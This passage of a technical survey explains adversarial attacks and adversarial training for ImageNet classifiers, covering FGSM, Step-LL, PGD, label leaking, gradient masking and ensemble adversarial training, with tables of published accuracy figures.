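# Adversarial training of ImageNet classifiers from Inception v3 to very deep residual networks

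## Adversarial examples, attacks and the two families of network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine learning system get it wrong. In image classification, the altered picture usually looks the same to a person as the original, but the classifier gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Adversarial training addresses this directly by generating such pictures throughout training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups tried to make this work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They began with single-step attacks on a network called Inception v3 and went on to residual networks of up to 638 layers. Those very deep networks are the main evidence for the claim that resistance to attack keeps rising with depth after accuracy on ordinary photographs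 has levelled off.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why tiny changes can do so much damage. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total grows with n even though each value changes by only ε, and a colour image of 299×299 pixels has 268,203 input values. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. On one ImageNet photograph, they changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a forerunner of Inception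 v3, by moving pixel values a single brightness level.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most by which an attacker may change any pixel value. With ε = 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 104 to 136. A red value of 250 can fall to 234 but can rise only to 255. The limit applies separately to each red, green and blue value in the image, so the attacker can change all of them by the full ε at once, as long as they stay on the scale. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write this budget as 16/255, or about 0.063.

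A limit of this kind is convenient, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it matches real threats poorly, since a real attacker need not respect it. They defend it by arguing that a network which fails such a narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

### FGSM, Step-LL and PGD

All three attacks use the loss, a number L(x, y) that is large when the network gives label y a low probability for image x. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

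The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_true))

Only the sign of the gradient matters, so at ε = 16 the red value of 120 rises to 136 if the gradient there is positive and falls to 104 if it is negative.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, favoured a variant, Step-LL, that pushes the image toward the class the network considers least likely, y_LL:

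x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants a low loss on a wrong label. The true label does not appear in the formula.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y_true)))

Here Π moves any pixel value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest value inside it. PGD-N means N such steps. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget; without the random start, it is the "basic iterative method" that Kurakin and colleagues used. At ε = 16 they took 20 steps of one brightness level each. If the gradient keeps its sign, the red value of 120 climbs to 136 in 16 steps and the projection cancels the remaining four. If the sign flips, the value moves back down, which cannot happen in a single-step attack. Against ordinary ImageNet networks, FGSM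 caused errors on 63% to 69% of images for budgets between 2 and 32, while a repeated version of Step-LL could cause errors on more than 99%.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks for testing defences on ImageNet, because they did not consider mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman a very meaningful failure. They also noted that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but not vice versa, so a robust accuracy of 40% against targeted attacks is a weaker result than 40% against untargeted attacks at the same budget. Several of the ImageNet results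 differ in which of the two kinds of attack they used.

A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can make adversarial images on a different network, since some of them will also fool the target, a property called transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers with the same budget, but the reverse is not true. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) describe black-box security as a more tractable goal for systems in use.

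### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem with two layers. With θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, it reads:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst permitted change to an image, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even the worst change does little harm. In practice, the program alternates between the two. It draws a small batch of images, called a minibatch, attacks each image with the weights held fixed, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats.

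Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the result of adversarial training depends on how well the attack approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many different maxima with nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that PGD comes about as close to the worst case as any gradient-based method can. They had no proof, and they allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

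PGD training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and the weight update needs one more pair, which is all that ordinary training needs. N-step PGD training therefore takes about N + 1 times as much computation, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Their measured ratio was slightly lower. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step training took 5,418 minutes, which is 6.9 times as long rather than 8. For the 30-step attacks used in some later experiments, the same formula gives 31 times. The ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD, which takes roughly four times the ordinary computation.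 Training on ImageNet adds to the computation because it has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, each with about 49 times as many pixels at the usual input size of 224×224.

### ImageNet, Inception v3 and residual networks

The full ImageNet collection holds some 14 million pictures. The experiments use the subset from its annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The organizers gathered candidate images from search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. A check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. The organizers keep the test labels secret, so researchers generally report accuracy on the validation set. The classes include 120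 breeds of dog, so many untargeted errors are easy to provoke.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced Inception v3. Like most image networks of its time, it consists mainly of convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image and record a weighted sum at each position. An Inception module runs several convolutions of different sizes on the same input and joins their outputs. To save computation, the designers replaced large grids with smaller ones. Two 3×3 convolutions in sequence cover the same area as one 5×5 convolution but use 28% fewer weights (18 instead of 25). The basic layout takes images of 299×299 pixels and is 42 layers deep. The finished network has fewer than 25 million parameters and reached 78.8% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images.

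Residual networks, or ResNets, solved a problem with depth itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on its training images. Overfitting could not explain this, since the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. The training procedure failed to find that solution. He and colleagues made it easy to find by adding a skip connection around every few layers, so that a block with input x outputs

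y = F(x) + x

and its layers need to learn only the correction F(x). A block that has nothing to contribute can shrink F toward zero. With skip connections the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points.

The deeper versions use blocks of three convolutions, plus one layer at each end of the network. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, ResNet-101 has 33 and ResNet-152 has 50; a 638-layer network would need 212. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% for ResNet-50 to 78.3% for ResNet-101 and 78.6% for ResNet-152, so the second 51 added layers improved it far less than the first 51. Extra depth can even reduce accuracy on a small dataset. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer network had an error rate of 7.93%, against 6.43% for the best 110-layer network, and He and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting.

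Both families rely on batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to make deep networks train faster. During training, the network takes each internal value, subtracts that value's mean over the current minibatch and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The output for one image therefore depends partly on the other images in its minibatch. After training, the network uses fixed averages in place of the minibatch statistics, so the same image always gets the same output. The method assumes that every image in a minibatch comes from the same distribution, which may not be true when a minibatch mixes clean and adversarial images.

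### Why attacks give only upper bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a specified attack. If the attack fails on an image, a better one may succeed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Combining attacks tightens this bound if the evaluator counts an image as correct only when the network withstands every attack on it, as Goodfellow (2018) recommends in *New CleverHans Feature*. Suppose one attack fools the network on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 different ones. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the network withstands both attacks on only 40 images.

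The overstatement can be large even for networks that resist PGD well. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new attack lowered the upper bound on an adversarially trained digit classifier's robust accuracy to more than 22 percentage points below the bound from a heavy PGD attack. Worse errors come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial images that exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking; they broke six completely and one in part. The warning signs they listed were single-step attacks beating iterative ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and any failure by an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image, since such an attack could make every image the same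 grey.

### What had worked by 2017

PGD training was the notable defence that held up in that examination, on small images. Mądry and colleagues had trained one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% after their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by about 77 out of 255. Changes that large are tolerable only because the digits are nearly black and white. The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20 at ε = 8. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% clean accuracy, so PGD training had lowered it by about eight points. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence with their own methods and still measured 47% accuracy.

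These figures have since risen considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. At the smaller budget of ε = 4, 30 robust ImageNet networks average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues also found that network size mattered more for robust classification than for ordinary classification. A boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side has to be more complex than one that separates only the images. Their smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but after PGD training they gave every image the same label. The loss on adversarial images fell as the networks grew. The researchers enlarged them mainly by adding filters to each layer, so their evidence concerns width and leaves the effect of depth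 open.

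## Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks (2016)

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI applied it to ImageNet by training Inception v3 on examples from single-step attacks. They also ran the first ImageNet tests of whether larger networks benefit more from adversarial training.

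### The training procedure

Training ran synchronously on 50 machines, each with a minibatch of 32 images, so every weight update used 1,600 images. Kurakin and colleagues give no reason for these numbers, but the ordinary training of Inception v3 had used the same number of machines, minibatch size and learning rate, and keeping them makes the two kinds of training easier to compare.

For each minibatch of 32 images, the program attacked 16 using the current weights, replaced them with the attacked versions, and computed one update from the mixture. The attacks add 16 forward and backward passes to the 32 that the update needs, so single-step adversarial training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training.

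Kurakin and colleagues put both clean and attacked images in each minibatch because they found this was necessary with batch normalization, which the small networks in earlier adversarial training had not used. They did not explain why it was necessary, but a likely reason is that the fixed averages batch normalization uses after training have to suit both kinds of image.

They chose by experiment to attack half of the 32 images in each minibatch. With four attacked images, the network reached 78.3% accuracy on clean images and 65.8% under Step-LL at ε = 16. With 16, it reached 77.6% and 75.4%. Attacking all 32 lowered clean accuracy to 76.3% and raised robust accuracy only slightly, to 75.8%.

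The loss gave the attacked images less weight than the clean ones:

loss = [ Σ L(x, y) over clean images + λ · Σ L(x′, y) over attacked images ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Here m = 32 is the minibatch size, k = 16 is the number of attacked images and λ = 0.3 is their relative weight. The denominator is 16 + 4.8 = 20.8, so the attacked half of the minibatch received about 23% of the total weight. The formula lets experimenters set the number and weight of attacked images separately. Kurakin and colleagues reported no comparison of 0.3 with other weights.

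They drew ε at random for each image, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. Each ε was the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16, so about 72% of attacked images had an ε below 8.

The choice of attack came from a comparison of nine ways of altering the training images, made after 90,000 iterations. Step-LL and a variant that targets a random wrong class performed best. Training on them kept clean accuracy at 76.3% and 76.4%, against 76.8% for ordinary training, and raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 from 36.7% to 72.2% and 72.5%. Training on random noise did not help.

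In Kurakin and colleagues' results, robustness to single-step attacks varied with the attack used in training, although they concluded that training on any one of them brings robustness to all. Training on FGSM with the network's predicted label instead of the true one raised accuracy under FGSM only to 40.0%. A network trained on a version that uses the gradient's actual values, rather than only their signs, scored 22.5% under Step-LL at ε = 16, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network, though the ordinary network had trained for longer.

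Training used only clean images for the first 10,000 iterations. This was for convenience, since many experiments could then start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial examples longer, by up to 40,000 iterations, lowered accuracy on strongly attacked images by as much as four percentage points. Training stopped at about 150,000 iterations because accuracy peaked between 130,000 and 150,000 and could then fall by a fraction of a point. At 1,600 images per iteration, that is 187 passes through the training set.

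### Results against one step and against many

The main results, in percent of validation images classified correctly, were as follows.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | ordinary | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Step-LL | adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative Step-LL | ordinary | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
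| Iterative Step-LL | adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Basic iterative | ordinary | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative | adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against Step-LL at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. On smaller datasets, it had improved clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regularizer, keeping a network from fitting its training images too closely. This helps when labelled images are few, but ImageNet networks still make many errors on their own training images, so regularizing them further can reduce accuracy.

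The adversarially trained network was more accurate against Step-LL at ε = 8 (74.5%) than at ε = 2 (73.5%). This is odd because ε = 8 allows every change that ε = 2 allows, so a good attack should never do worse with the larger ε. But Step-LL always takes a single step of size ε, and a larger step can overshoot nearby images that would have fooled the network.

Repeating Step-LL in steps of one brightness level removed almost all of the protection. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of images correctly, against 0.7% for the ordinary one. The basic iterative attack left 23.2% correct, slightly less than for the ordinary network. That figure overstates the network's robustness, because any wrong label counts as a success for the basic iterative attack, and iterative Step-LL had already produced wrong labels for 98.5% of the images at the same ε. Tramèr and colleagues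 later traced the network's high single-step scores to gradient masking.

Researchers are still studying this kind of failure, which they call catastrophic overfitting when it occurs partway through training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked an 18-layer residual network during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training images, though it still withstood FGSM.

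Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and evaluated networks at points between that average and the collapsed weights. Along this path the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust average. Kurakin and colleagues reported multi-step results only after 140,000 iterations, so their figures do not show whether Inception v3 was robust to multi-step attacks earlier in training.

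They also tried training on multi-step attacks but reported, without giving figures, that the network gained no robustness and lost a significant amount of clean accuracy. Computation was another obstacle, since training with 20-step attacks on half of each minibatch takes about 11 times as much as ordinary training, compared with 1.5 times for one-step attacks. They thought that robustness to such a wide class of attacks might require much larger networks. Within a year, Mądry and colleagues had made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

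Changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, helped a little against weak multi-step attacks. A function whose output falls toward zero for large inputs raised accuracy under iterative Step-LL at ε = 2 from 30.2% to 47.0%. At ε = 16, accuracy reached only 2.4%. The change also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on clean images and by almost ten points under single-step Step-LL.

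Kurakin and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between networks. They attacked 1,000 images on one network at ε = 16, kept the attacked images that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled a second network. Between two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training images, 56% to 58% of FGSM images transferred, but only 13% to 15% of iterative Step-LL images did. They inferred that the attacks most dangerous to their network would be of little use to a black-box attacker. However, every network in this test had received ordinary training, so the test did not measure how well a defended network classifies transferred images. Tramèr and colleagues measured this and found the defended network considerably weaker than expected.

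### Label leaking

A network trained on FGSM instead of Step-LL was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% after an FGSM attack at ε = 16, so the attack turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 5,200 of the 50,000 validation images. A network trained and tested on Step-LL with the same schedule showed the expected drop, from 77.3% on clean images to 72.0% on attacked ones.

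Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. They define an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made using the true label but misclassifies the version made without it.

Their explanation starts with FGSM's use of the true label to compute the pattern it adds to an image. Suppose a network cannot decide whether a photograph shows a husky or a malamute. FGSM adds one pattern if the true label is "husky" and a different one if it is "malamute", in each case to make the true label less likely. Because FGSM computes each pattern in a single predictable operation, a network that trains on millions of them can learn to recognize the pattern and infer the label from it.

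In support of this, they reported that the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. They found that an MNIST classifier from 2014 had also leaked labels, on 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε of about 77. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leaks prevented. They advised against measuring robustness using FGSM with the true label and recommended using the network's top prediction instead of that label.

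Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found the effect in networks that had never trained on attacks made with true labels. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using the procedure from the ImageNet experiment, with Step-LL as the attack. The network correctly classified 92.3% of clean images, 95.2% of images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 16, and 9.2% of images perturbed by the basic iterative attack at ε = 4.

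Na and colleagues explained this by the shape of the loss. FGSM follows the gradient at the clean image, however large the budget is. They measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean and attacked images, averaged over 128 images. In a 20-layer network trained on Step-LL, the correlation fell quickly as ε grew and became slightly negative between ε = 1 and ε = 3. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss on the true label, so the attack begins to help the network. On this view, label leaking is a natural result of single-step adversarial training, whether or not the training attack uses true labels.

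This finding counts against part of the original explanation, since a network evidently does not need to train on patterns made from true labels. The appendix by Kurakin and colleagues also suggests this. Their Step-LL network became more accurate as ε grew under some other single-step attacks, which they attributed to label leaking. But the two accounts agree on more than they seem to. Na and colleagues still used the true label to make the FGSM test images, and their argument depends on this, because the direction that starts to lower the loss on the true label was computed from that label.

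The gradient account also doesn't clearly explain why accuracy rises above the clean level. The correlation's change of sign can explain why accuracy starts to recover, but the negative correlation is slight and covers a narrow range of budgets. At ε = 2, inside that range, the 110-layer network's accuracy under FGSM was 86.0%, still well below its clean accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues' shorter explanation was that FGSM produces such a restricted set of adversarial examples that the network can overfit to them. They added that this matters less for small ε, where the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar images.

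Later work on catastrophic overfitting supports the idea of a recognizable trace. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that the perturbation comes to contain label information that dominates the network's predictions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested a similar idea by intervening in training. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at ε = 16 on a single-step attack with a random start, ended with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10. When they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalized new perturbations for resembling it, the network did not collapse and ended with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10. This intervention is better evidence for class-specific patterns than a correlation would be, though it comes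 from small images and a network that had collapsed.

Some of the disagreement is about the definition of "label leaking". Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, use the term for any case in which accuracy is higher at a larger ε than at a smaller one. By that definition, even the Step-LL network used as the leak-free example showed slight leaking, since its accuracy rose from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8.

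Vivek and colleagues also rejected the advice to train on Step-LL. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, they found that FGSM was the stronger attack, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained with either method, and they argued that training should use the stronger attack. On ImageNet, however, Step-LL was stronger against ordinary Inception v3 networks at ε = 16, leaving them with about 30% accuracy compared with about 35% under FGSM, so Kurakin and colleagues' original advice was reasonable for that dataset.

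### Two tests of capacity

Kurakin and colleagues first made the network deeper by adding two Inception blocks. After adversarial training, the deeper network reached 78.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 77.6% for the original. Under the Step-LL attack, its advantage shrank steadily from 1.9 points at ε = 2 to 0.5 points at ε = 16, where the deeper network scored 74.4%. They concluded that deeper networks benefit more from adversarial training.

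The figures for ordinary training make this conclusion doubtful. Without adversarial training, the same two blocks raised accuracy under Step-LL by 2.1 to 2.8 points, more than they did with adversarial training. At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44.4 points in the original network and 42.8 in the deeper one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarially trained networks were already close to their clean accuracy and had little room to improve. Still, the extra blocks seem to have helped with or without adversarial training.

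The gains are also small compared with the differences between similar networks. Kurakin and colleagues report two more Inception v3 networks of the original size trained on Step-LL. The three networks of this size scored 73.9%, 74.5% and 75.4% at ε = 16, a spread three times as large as the gain from depth. The deeper network beat all three at ε = 2 and ε = 4, but not at ε = 8 or ε = 16. With only one run of the deeper network, its gain at ε = 16 could easily be chance.

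Adding blocks had changed many aspects of the architecture at once, so they ran a more controlled test. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the layout the same. For each ρ, they trained one network normally and another on Step-LL examples. Filters are the grids of weights in a convolution, and each one takes input from all the filters in the previous layer, so doubling their number roughly quadruples the weights. The largest network therefore had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest.

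Clean accuracy rose with ρ throughout, though more and more slowly, so a rise in robust accuracy alone might only have reflected a better classifier. As their measure of robustness they used a ratio:

accuracy ratio = accuracy on attacked images / accuracy on clean images

For the original networks under Step-LL at ε = 16, the ratio is 29.5/78.4 = 0.38 after ordinary training and 73.9/77.6 = 0.95 after adversarial training. A ratio of 1 means the attack has no net effect on accuracy. A ratio above 1, such as the 1.14 for the network trained and tested on FGSM, is a sign of a defective attack.

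For adversarially trained networks, the ratio against single-step attacks rose consistently with size and approached 1 at ρ = 2. The researchers could not train networks large enough to find where the rise ends. Among ordinary networks, an intermediate size was the most robust, and the researchers suggested that the largest might have begun to overfit. Against multi-step attacks, larger adversarially trained networks still tended to do better, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1.

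The clearest trend is therefore in single-step attacks, which the networks had learned to weaken. A larger network can fit the training images more robustly, but it can also curve its loss around each image so that a single gradient misleads the attacker. Either would raise the single-step ratio. The multi-step results are better evidence of real robustness, but the original network's ratio under iterative Step-LL was only 0.02 at ε = 16, so even tripling it would leave robust accuracy below 5%.

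The filter test also did not vary depth, so the only evidence about depth comes from the two added blocks. Because clean accuracy was still rising at ρ = 2, the test could not show whether robustness keeps growing after clean accuracy stops rising.

Mądry and colleagues agreed that capacity matters, based on evidence from PGD training. They differed on ordinary training, where they found that larger networks withstood single-step attacks better than smaller ones, most clearly at small ε.

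## Why single-step training failed, and training on attacks from other networks (2017)

After training on Step-LL, Inception v3 resisted that attack but misclassified almost every image when the attacker repeated it in small steps. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, explained why. Single-step training can lower its loss by making the network robust, or by curving the loss surface around each image so that a single gradient step no longer finds an effective attack. Their measurements on Inception v3 suggested that the second effect was the main one.

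### How a loss can mislead a single-step attack

Adversarial training aims to minimize the highest loss within the perturbation budget. Single-step training substitutes the loss at the one point the attack reaches:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

In a robust network this quantity is low because the loss is low everywhere within the budget. But it can also be low when the loss is high at some points within the budget and the attack misses them, a solution that Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum. Both kinds of network can have the same training loss, so the objective does not favour the robust one. The problem arises because the attack follows a gradient that depends on the weights being trained.

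An example with a single pixel value shows how this works. Let d be the change to that value as a fraction of the budget, from −1 to 1, and let the loss on the true label be

L(d) = 0.1 + d + 2.5d² − 3d³

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, so the clean image's loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 90%. The slope is 1 + 5d − 9d², which equals 1 at d = 0. Since this is positive, FGSM moves to d = 1, where the loss is 0.1 + 1 + 2.5 − 3 = 0.6. The true label still has a probability of 55% there, so the attack fails. At d = −1, the loss is 0.1 − 1 + 2.5 + 3 = 4.6 and the probability is 1%. FGSM misses this adversarial image because the slope at the clean image points in the opposite direction.

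The misleading slope extends only a short way and turns negative just below d = −0.15. If the attacker first moves to d = −0.5, the slope there is −3.75, and another step of 0.5 in the direction of rising loss reaches d = −1, where the loss is 4.6. A first move to d = +0.5 would lead to d = 1 instead, so a random first step succeeds half the time in this example.

Small repeated steps from d = 0 would also fail here because they would stop at a peak near d = 0.71, where the loss is about 1.0. A real image has hundreds of thousands of values to change, so a multi-step attack has many more ways around such a peak.

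### Evidence of gradient masking in Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues measured the strength of the single-step attack, Step-LL, by comparing the loss it reached on 1,000 test images with the highest loss that an iterative attack found. On average, Step-LL reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, a more accurate network that adds skip connections to Inception modules, adversarial training reduced the share from 17% to 8%. The true percentages may be even lower, because the iterative attack can also miss the maximum loss.

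The two attacks also moved in less similar directions after adversarial training. The cosine similarity between their perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the single-step attack weakened because the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, not because the loss was nearly flat.

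Attacks from other networks revealed the problem. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of 10,000 images when Step-LL used the network's own gradient, and 36.3% when the images were made on an ordinary Inception v4. It already misclassified 22.0% of the clean images, so the attacks added about 5 and 14 points of error respectively. The black-box attack was stronger than the white-box one, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues later listed. Adversarial training still gave some protection against the transferred attack, since an ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of the Inception v4 images.

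Tramèr and colleagues also tested the attacked images on networks without adversarial training. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images made on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained Inception v3. Inception v4 had never trained on the attack's patterns, so the images made on the adversarially trained network must have been weaker, at least against ordinary networks. This is hard to explain if adversarial training merely taught the network to recognize those patterns, as some accounts of label leaking suggest.

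The degenerate minimum requires a network flexible enough for its loss to curve sharply near each image. On MNIST, FGSM's share of the best loss fell from 17% and 25% to 0% in two convolutional networks. In a simpler network without convolutions, whose loss was closer to linear, it fell from 49% to 16%. The networks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of capacity, but the results support the suspicion that a larger network may score better against single-step attacks partly because it masks its gradients more effectively.

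The collapse that Pan tracked on CIFAR-10 involved the same kind of masking. Over 100 minibatches, the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose from 73% to 80%, because the training attack had become so weak that the network was in effect training on clean images. Accuracy rose even under a three-step attack (PGD-3), reaching 86%, so an evaluation with only a few steps can make a masked network look robust.

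### Adding a random step

If the misleading slope covers only a small region around the clean image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y_true))

The attack still computes only one gradient. With ε = 16 and α = 8, a red value of 120 first moves at random to 112 or 128, then moves by another 8 in the direction set by the gradient's sign. It ends at 104 or 136 if the two moves agree and returns to 120 if they cancel. If the directions of the two moves are unrelated, about half the values should end up unchanged, so the attack uses much less of the allowed perturbation than FGSM.

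On ImageNet, they added the random step to Step-LL and compared this attack with one that takes two ordinary gradient steps. The figures are error rates in percent at ε = 16.

| Network | Training | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two-step Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
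| Inception ResNet v2 | adversarial | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It raised the error more than two gradient steps did, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the clean image. This was not true of Inception ResNet v2, so its masking seems to have been less severe.

The random step mainly helps white-box attackers, because it makes the images transfer less well to other networks. When the attacker made the images on Inception v4, adding the random step lowered the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 36.3% to 31.4%.

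Training on the new attack, R+FGSM, did not solve the problem at first. An MNIST network trained this way classified more than 90% of images correctly under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under PGD-20. *Fast is better than free* (2020) made a similar method work by adjusting the step sizes and stopping early, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the method still collapsed at larger perturbation budgets.

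### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the attacks from other networks. It starts with several ordinary networks with fixed weights. For each minibatch, the program randomly picks either one of these networks or the network being trained. It computes Step-LL perturbations on the chosen network for half of the images, replaces those images with the attacked versions, and updates the network being trained on the whole minibatch. When the perturbations come from a fixed network, training cannot lower the loss by making them weaker.

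They trained three networks in this way:

| Network under training | Fixed source networks |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, ResNet-50 (v2) |
| Inception v3, four sources | Inception v3, ResNet-50 (v2), Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

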